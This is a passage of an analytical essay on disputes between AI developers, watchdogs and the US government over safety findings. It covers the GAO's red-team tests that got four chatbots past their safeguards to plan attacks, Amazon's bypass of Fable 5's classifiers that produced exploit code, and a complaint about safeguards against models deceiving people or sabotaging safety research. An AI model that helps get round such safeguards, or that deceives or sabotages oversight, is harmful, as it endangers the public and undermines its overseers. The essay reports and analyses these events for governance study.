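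The California law soon led to a dispute. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, and its chief executive said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category of the company's own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

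OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said the model's safety report had clarified it. OpenAI concluded from proxy tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked such autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

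This dispute combines uncertainty about what the framework means with uncertainty about the model's autonomy. A court can determine the framework's meaning from a public text, and private information matters little to that question. The claim about autonomy is that the model cannot do something, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Because the framework and the safety report were public, outsiders could raise the complaint without any power to inspect the model. They couldn't settle it, because only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. His office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so neither side could infer anything from its silence.

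The law may also make developers' standards vaguer, which its supporters didn't want, because a developer that writes its own standard and risks millions of dollars for breaching it has a reason to make the next version less specific. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law sets a low floor by requiring developers to adopt a plan of their choice, change it when necessary, and be honest about it.

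### A finding published with the names removed

An agency can publish a finding while withholding its most dangerous parts, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, did in November 2026. In the spring, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They sought help with a bombing from two of the platforms and with an attack on the electrical grid from the other two. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), all four refused some requests, but the investigators got past the safeguards of each in less than 12 hours. The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the developers didn't know at the time that their platforms were being tested.

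The GAO report omits the prompts, the methods, and which platform produced which result. Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, described a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release it at all (Cybernews, *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). He thought staying quiet would amount to ignoring the problem.

The companies' replies resemble the disagreements between competent testers described at the beginning. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary web search. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'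 own. OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and said the model generally refused more often and gave safer answers, but nobody verified this independently. Google pointed out that the tests used earlier models.

The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. If a 12-hour effort succeeded against only 47% of platforms, four successes out of four would still happen about one time in twenty. The tests are strong evidence that people can bypass such safeguards, but weak evidence of how often they would succeed. They don't provide evidence that one developer's safeguards are worse than another's, because the platforms received different tasks.

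Removing the names also weakens the report's effect on bargaining. The report then lowers the public's opinion of all four companies equally, so a company whose safeguards failed badly faces no more pressure than one whose model gave vague or inaccurate help. OpenAI evidently had the records of its own test, and if the others did too, each company could compare its results with the published summaries and announce which were its own. By the unravelling argument, the company with the mildest results should do this first, followed by the company with the next mildest. But each has a reason to hesitate, because the announcement would also confirm that its product had helped to plan an attack.

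### The suit over US testing records

The American government has been more secretive about its own reviews. In early August 2026, the White House announced a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the names of those involved and the legal authority for it, then sued four agencies on September 1. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) reports that the group filed the suit in federal court in Washington and called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

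In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get access to them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Allen also argues that this administration has used regulatory power to favour some companies over others. The public can't check whether it is doing so here.

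The two sides agreed in September on which records the government would look for, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Its letter of October 30 withheld all 30 records that it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the contents of the accompanying index:

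- a seven-page text of the framework, dated July 31
- a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, naming the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release

The government claims that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. It also argues that the partner names come from confidential customer lists and that privileges for presidential and legal advice cover the draft order. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

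The national-security exemption is hard to reconcile with earlier reports because it protects only classified records. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the framework was not classified, although a benchmark for deciding which models count as frontier models was. A spokesman said at the time that the framework's being unclassified didn't mean everyone would get to see it. The government may have classified the text later, or the court may reject that part of the claim.

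The American centre that tests models has also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August Congress began asking why, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, which cites the Associated Press.

### When secrecy is worth its price

The security argument for secrecy is strongest for test methods. A prompt that defeats a safeguard works for anyone who reads it until the developer repairs the flaw, and a recipe for an attack may stay useful for years. There is also a good case for keeping some test questions secret, since a developer that knows them can train a model to do well on them or to stay just below a threshold. In both cases the regulator can publish the result, the date and the effort involved without revealing the method or the questions.

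This argument doesn't extend easily to the American records. The index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, doesn't appear to list any test results or attack methods. The framework contains rules, and the emails are closer to terms of settlement, because they determine who may use a model that isn't available to the public. The partners' names might help a spy decide which organisation to break into, but it is harder to see how an attacker could use the legal basis for the review.

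Companies in the scheme presumably know its rules already, so keeping the text secret has little effect on their bargaining. Secrecy matters more to newcomers, which must guess what the government will demand, and to foreign regulators and courts. It also keeps the public from noticing if a favoured company gets better terms. A judge or a cleared auditor could check for that without publishing anything, but the public would then have to trust the judge or auditor.

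Secrecy about evidence also makes settlement less likely, as in the one-round model. Showing classified evidence to a few cleared employees of the developer would provide most of the benefit of publication, if those employees had the authority to settle.

### Models of media scrutiny

Journalists can put pressure on developers even where no regulator does. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that do well instead of calculating an equilibrium. Developers build either safe or unsafe products. Users have four strategies: always adopt, never adopt, follow a free news source that guesses at random, or pay for a better one that correctly identifies a developer's behaviour with probability $q$.

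If all users follow the good source, a safe developer makes a sale with probability $q$ and an unsafe one with probability $1-q$. Safety therefore pays when

$$(2q-1)\,b_c > c_c$$

where $b_c$ is the developer's benefit from a sale and $c_c$ is the extra cost of building safely. With $b_c = 0.4$ and $q = 0.9$, as in many of the model's simulations, developers will pay up to 0.32 for safety. With a source that is right 60% of the time, they will pay only 0.08.

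However, users have less reason to read the news as more developers become safe. Suppose a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and gives up 0.05 to get good-quality news. Once more than about 88% of developers are safe, the user does better to adopt everything without reading the news. Unsafe developers then exploit the inattentive users, which makes good-quality news valuable again and restarts the cycle. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found such cycles repeatedly, but whether they persisted depended on the starting point. In one example, the cycles persisted when half of developers were safe at the start, but when only 45% were, the population ended with only unsafe products and no users. Of more than a million starting points, 38.6% led to that outcome.

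The main difficulty in applying this model to capability findings is that it assumes an unsafe product harms its user, who therefore has a selfish reason to avoid it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out harm to society at large. An AI system that helps someone attack a power grid may serve its other customers well, and they may keep paying for it after reading about the danger. News coverage could still work by alarming employees, investors or legislators, but the model includes none of them.

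Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a regulator and let commentators choose whether to investigate. An investigation costs $c_I$ and guarantees a correct recommendation. Without one, the commentator is wrong with probability $p_w$, in which case it forgoes the reputational benefit $b_I$ of being right and suffers a loss $c_w$. If a share $y$ of users follow the commentator's advice, investigating pays when

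$$y\,p_w\,(b_I + c_w) > c_I$$

With $p_w = 0.5$ and both reputational stakes equal to 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile only if more than half of users are attentive. An investigation that costs 5 isn't worthwhile even if all users are attentive and the benefit of being right rises to 5. Expensive investigations of AI systems may therefore need funding from someone other than readers.

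Balabanova and colleagues also compare commentators who investigate developers with those who investigate regulators. In the model, accurate reports about developers can make formal regulation unnecessary because users avoid the unsafe products. Accurate reports about regulators keep regulators effective and developers safe over a wide range of conditions, though this can fail when regulation is very expensive and even unsafe AI brings users some benefit. Users in the model avoid unsafe products because they bear the harm, so reports about regulators seem more promising for dangers that fall on other people. Such reports depend on journalists being able to find out what the regulator did. The model assumes that anyone who pays for an investigation will succeed, but Protect Democracy paid for a lawsuit and has so far received only a list of withheld records.

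## Checking the models against the Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw two new AI models because officials believed people could get past the safeguards on one of them. The two sides settled 18 days later. Anthropic published by far the most detailed account, so much of the evidence comes from a party to the dispute. The Commerce Department's letters and testimony, and anonymous briefings from both sides, provide enough of the government's account for a rough check of the bargaining models.

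### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers to block requests that could help a hacker. The government had notice of the release and didn't object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

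Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with the White House and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the subject came up almost by accident, on a call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a source who says Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback.

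On June 12 officials asked Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official claimed to have spent hours "begging them" to cooperate. Officials also said they had initially heard that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat, which the company called "absolutely false".

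At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials had wanted a full shutdown all along, and that the order mentioned only foreigners because export control was the one legal tool they could use immediately.

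### Two accounts of the finding

The administration treated the bypass as serious. Officials told Fox Business that it unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

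The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The Commerce Department's fullest explanation came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments were the job of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the law didn't require them to.

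Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company complained that the government had supplied only verbal evidence, and described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known. By the end of the month, it had published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which confirmed that Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had then given the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it.

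Anthropic also explained how a bypass could succeed without being dangerous. As a safety margin, it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin unusually wide for Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method only got through requests that fell within the margin.

Outsiders who saw the Amazon report mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Independent researchers found that Amazon had not fully broken the safeguards, according to *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Christakis cites New York Times reporting that some of the officials involved later considered the Amazon report misleading.

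The comparison with weaker models doesn't fully address the government's worry. It shows that what Amazon obtained was available elsewhere, but not how much more someone could obtain by developing the same method, which matters because the model behind the filters is much stronger than the ones in the comparison. Anthropic's evidence on this point is that thousands of hours of testing by several organisations had produced no universal jailbreak. That is reassuring, but a tester who believed that one gap in the filters makes others more likely could still want it closed before the model went back on sale.

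### What each side knew alone

Anthropic knew how its classifiers worked, how wide the safety margin was, how quickly it could train a replacement, and what the shutdown was costing. The government had seen part of the safety evidence because its testers had worked on Fable 5 before release, but it had to rely on the company's account for much of the rest.

The government knew the NSA's view of the Amazon report and had results from tests on its own secure systems. An official told AP that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computers within hours, though it could not necessarily have exploited them in that time. Anthropic took part in those tests, so it may already have known the results. Officials also suspected that people in China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House never raised this in conversations with the company (Nolan,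 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

Each side could therefore be sincere and still misjudge the other. A company that knew only of a minor bypass would attribute the alarm to a misunderstanding, the word Anthropic used on June 12. An official who had just read about Mythos and classified networks would take a calm reply as evidence of carelessness. Axios quotes a source familiar with the government's thinking who complained of the company's "lack of seriousness".

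### The talks and the terms

Senior Anthropic technical staff reached Washington on June 14 and met Commerce Department officials the next day. The talks had ended by June 16 with the controls still in place. On June 18 Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, including a joint framework for judging future bypasses. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei took a hands-off role while a co-founder, Tom Brown, dealt with Lutnick, and that people familiar with the talks thought this reduced friction.

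On June 26 Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He wrote of "significant progress" and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the list or the licence requirement. Fable 5 stayed off the market until Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

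The settlement had several parts, which Anthropic described when it announced the return of Fable 5:

- A new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which then go to a weaker model.
- CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says that its researchers found them "extraordinarily strong".
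- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the government will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand.
- Anthropic will tell the government promptly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for testing, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating the severity of bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic and the government argued about the first of these throughout June without an agreed way to measure it.

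The government has said much less about the terms. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick wrote only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Nobody outside the government and Anthropic has seen a signed agreement, so it is unclear which of Anthropic's promises were conditions of release and which were offers.

### How to compare a model with a case

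It is easy to make a bargaining model fit a story whose ending is known. A more careful comparison has four steps.

1. Identify the players, their demands, and what each side gets while the dispute continues. Use only documents from before the settlement, and if possible have someone do it who doesn't know how the dispute ended.
2. Write down what each model predicts, including anything it rules out.
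3. Set the facts beside the predictions and note who reported each fact.
4. Ask how likely each fact would be under each model. A fact that is equally likely under all of them is no help, however well they all predict it.

The table applies the second and third steps to one-round talks with a final offer, the war of attrition, and an exchange of evidence. In the last of these, each side starts with part of the evidence, they test the system together, and they settle close to what the combined evidence supports. This model combines earlier results about evidence that the other side can check. Its predictions for this dispute apply those results but have not been proved as a theorem.

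| | One-round talks | War of attrition | Exchange of evidence | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | None | Lasts until one side gives way, at an unpredictable time | Lasts as long as the tests | 18 days |
| Who gives way | The side with bad news about its own case | One side, completely | Both, towards the shared evidence | Apparently both |
| Partial agreement | Only as the final terms | None | Likely, one issue at a time | Mythos 5 back for some users after 14 days |
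| Joint testing | No role | No role | Essential | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Public statements | No role | Firm until the end | Softer as results arrive | Firm at first, conciliatory by June 26 |

The one-round model describes June 12 fairly well but the rest of the month badly. Officials made a final offer with a deadline, and the company, which thought its case was strong, turned it down. Suppose Anthropic would have lost 1 by withdrawing voluntarily and 1.5 under export controls, counting the legal threat and the embarrassment. Refusing then made sense if the company thought the chance that the government would carry out its threat was below two-thirds. It had reason to doubt the threat, because the Commerce Department had never used this power. But in the model, a refusal leads to a contest that settles the dispute. Here, it led to Lutnick's letter, which was the government's own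 decision, made without a court or independent tester, and the bargaining continued afterwards.

The length of the dispute is poor evidence for or against the war of attrition. In the main example of obstinate bargainers, where the two sides gave way at a combined rate of 5% a day, about 19% of disputes were still open after 18 days, so a dispute this long would be only somewhat unusual. The length also roughly fits what security experts said at the time, which was that a fix would take weeks of research, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times article in The Irish Times. Perhaps the parties agreed early on what had to happen and spent most of the 18 days building and testing the classifier.

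The ending looks like better evidence, though how to read it depends on which government demand one counts. A pure war of attrition ends on one side's original terms, whereas here the model came back to the public with tighter filters and a promise of closer cooperation. Herrera and Nolan report that on June 12 the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the bypass or remove the models. If that was the demand, the government won outright, because Anthropic removed the models, fixed the bypass and got them back. But according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan mention, officials later insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic never promised that and thinks it impossible, so if that was the demand, the government conceded a lot.

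Anthropic's opening position is just as hard to determine. In its first statement, the company stood by its existing safeguards and objected to the recall, but a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. If Anthropic was willing to make fixes from the start, it may have conceded little by training a new classifier.

The partial clearance on June 26 favours the exchange-of-evidence model, although the war-of-attrition model could also be made to fit. In a war of attrition, any concession soon leads to collapse, and the government lifted the remaining restrictions four days after it cleared Mythos 5. But that clearance covered only named organisations that the government had checked, while Fable 5 waited until the new classifier was ready. Because Mythos 5 has weaker safeguards, releasing it first makes sense only if the main remaining doubt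 was about who would use the models. Lutnick's stated concern about diversion is consistent with that.

Joint testing most clearly separates the models, because its only purpose in a war of attrition would be to let one side give way gracefully. The testing wasn't the neutral re-test that a designer of mediation would want, since CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. It also didn't simply vindicate one side. If CAISI had accepted that the bypass was harmless, and that had been officials' only concern, they could have lifted the controls without a new classifier. The parties appear to have exchanged evidence and bargained over what to do about the remaining doubt.

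Both sides also spoke in public, which should have prolonged the dispute. In the earlier example in which each side had announced its demand and would lose face by retreating, about 65% of disputes were still open after 18 days. The settlement let both sides avoid most of that embarrassment. Hindustan Times reported that some officials wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it could have handled the release better, but the company's June 30 announcement contains no such admission. Anthropic continued to call the bypass minor, and Lutnick could say that his department had analysed and approved the model.

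### Who paid for the delay

The restriction was in force throughout the talks, so Anthropic lost customers' business every day while the government already had the protection it had asked for. The shutdown also came at a bad time because Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* pointed out that a company can hardly go public at nearly $1 trillion with a key product off the market. The concern remained after the dispute ended, and Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that similar actions could happen again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

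Waiting had some drawbacks for the government too. Companies had been using Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers found them, and more than a hundred technology executives signed a letter asking for the controls to end, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The doubtful legal basis for the controls was another risk. None of the accounts mentions a lawsuit over them, but the longer they lasted, the more reason Anthropic had to sue. If a judge had ruled against the department, it would have lost the power to impose such controls on every other developer as well.

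Models in which the impatient side gets worse terms predict that Anthropic should have conceded more. Whether it did is unclear, because by its own account it had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years and favoured common rules for the industry. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a return to the previous situation with closer cooperation added. The government gained little from its stronger position if most of Anthropic's promises required little sacrifice, but it may have gained a great deal if early access allows officials to delay the next release.

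The settlement rules out the basic game's description of the government, in which the regulator's payoff was the share of the restriction in force, $x$. Such a regulator would have kept the controls for as long as the law allowed, because it already had $x = 1$ without conceding anything. The government gave them up in 18 days, so it must have wanted something that only an agreement could provide, such as a repaired classifier, or seen some value in having the model on sale. Lutnick's public reason for the release, American leadership in AI, suggests the latter. A model of this case should therefore use a regulator that wants the restriction to match the danger, or include the loss from restricting a useful product.

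### Other explanations

All three models leave out the parties' existing dislike of each other. Their February quarrel over military use was still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked the two disputes, posting that every passing day proved his department right to have thrown the company out. The controls covered only Anthropic, although AI models from its competitor OpenAI had shown comparable abilities, according to The Irish Times.

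The administration denied any connection, and some facts support it. The Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models. The published terms don't mention weapons or surveillance, which is odd if the controls were meant to win that argument. Later in June, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, so Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure, though OpenAI got a request and not an order. The feud probably mattered more by reducing officials' trust in Anthropic. Those who already considered the company arrogant would discount its assurances and so need to do more of their own testing.

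A dispute over access to Mythos fits the evidence better. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post, so a story that shifts attention away from Amazon's report deserves some caution. But according to Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, Wired also reported, from its own sources, that the row over the Korean company came first and the Amazon finding compounded it. This would explain why Lutnick wrote about diversion and why the first clearance was a list of names. If this account is right, the Fable 5 dispute was only partly about a capability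 finding, and a model with one disputed fact leaves out much of the bargaining.

Lobbying is harder to assess. At least five companies besides Amazon called officials before the order, but the reports don't name them. If they were Anthropic's competitors, their evidence deserves less weight. Amazon is harder to suspect of a commercial motive, since it had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, and Jassy told Bessent that his concern extended to every developer's frontier models. Executives also lobbied in the other direction, but their letter is dated June 14 and the controls on Fable 5 lasted another 16 days, so the letter can't have been enough by itself to end them.

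The dispute may also have been a simple mistake. Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that the government and Anthropic couldn't communicate effectively. On this view, officials read a research report as proof of a broad failure, the company was slow to understand how alarmed they were, and a few calm technical meetings would have resolved it. The New York Times report about officials' later doubts supports this. But on June 12 the government already had Anthropic's main argument, that other models could do the same. If that argument cleared up the misunderstanding, it is hard to see why the June 15 meeting didn't end the dispute, unless officials needed a visible fix before they could reverse themselves.

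The episode could also have been a warning to other developers, as in the chain-store game. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had presented the release as the first test of its new executive order, under which developers may voluntarily show it their models before release. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored that process. OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 is what the game predicts, but a company that wanted to avoid trouble for a few weeks would be expected to do the same. OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default.

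### Why one case can't decide, and what would

A single dispute can prove little about which model is right. Suppose that exchanges of evidence end in a compromise after joint tests 60% of the time, and that wars of attrition end in something that looks the same 20% of the time. Someone who began with even odds should, after seeing such a compromise, put the probability of an exchange of evidence at 75%. If the demands are so unclear that a war of attrition would look like this 40% of the time, the probability falls to 60%. Reaching 99% would take five independent disputes with this outcome if the rate for wars of attrition is 20%, or twelve if it is 40%.

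The facts within this case are not independent either. The new classifier, the CAISI tests and the release of Fable 5 were stages of one process, so counting them as three confirmations would exaggerate the evidence. Most of the facts also come from Anthropic's announcement, and the company was about to sell shares, so it had reason to describe the outcome as a technical collaboration rather than a surrender. The dispute is also well known because it went badly. If another developer had quietly fixed a problem the same day officials asked, there might be no record to compare.

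Better records would help more than cleverer models:

- **Dated offers.** Offers that changed when test results arrived would point to an exchange of evidence, and fixed ones to a war of attrition. The drafts that passed between Brown and Lutnick would show which happened.
- **Dates of the technical work.** If the classifier was ready on June 29, engineering explains most of the delay. If it was ready on June 18, the parties spent the remaining 12 days bargaining over something else.
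- **Test results.** CAISI's results from before June 9, from the talks and from the final check would show whether its opinion changed, and whether officials acted on it. If CAISI had considered the original safeguards adequate all along, the controls rested on something other than the finding.
- **The access lists.** Comparing the 111 approved organisations, Anthropic's additions and the list of June 26 would show how much of the dispute was about who could use Mythos.

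The documents from June can't separate some of these explanations, but later disputes could. A similar finding against a developer on good terms with the administration would test the theory about the Pentagon, provided that the government learned of the finding in the same way and the model was already on sale. A European dispute in which the model stayed on sale would test the role of delay. If that developer gave up as much as Anthropic did, the daily losses from the shutdown probably weren't why Anthropic conceded.
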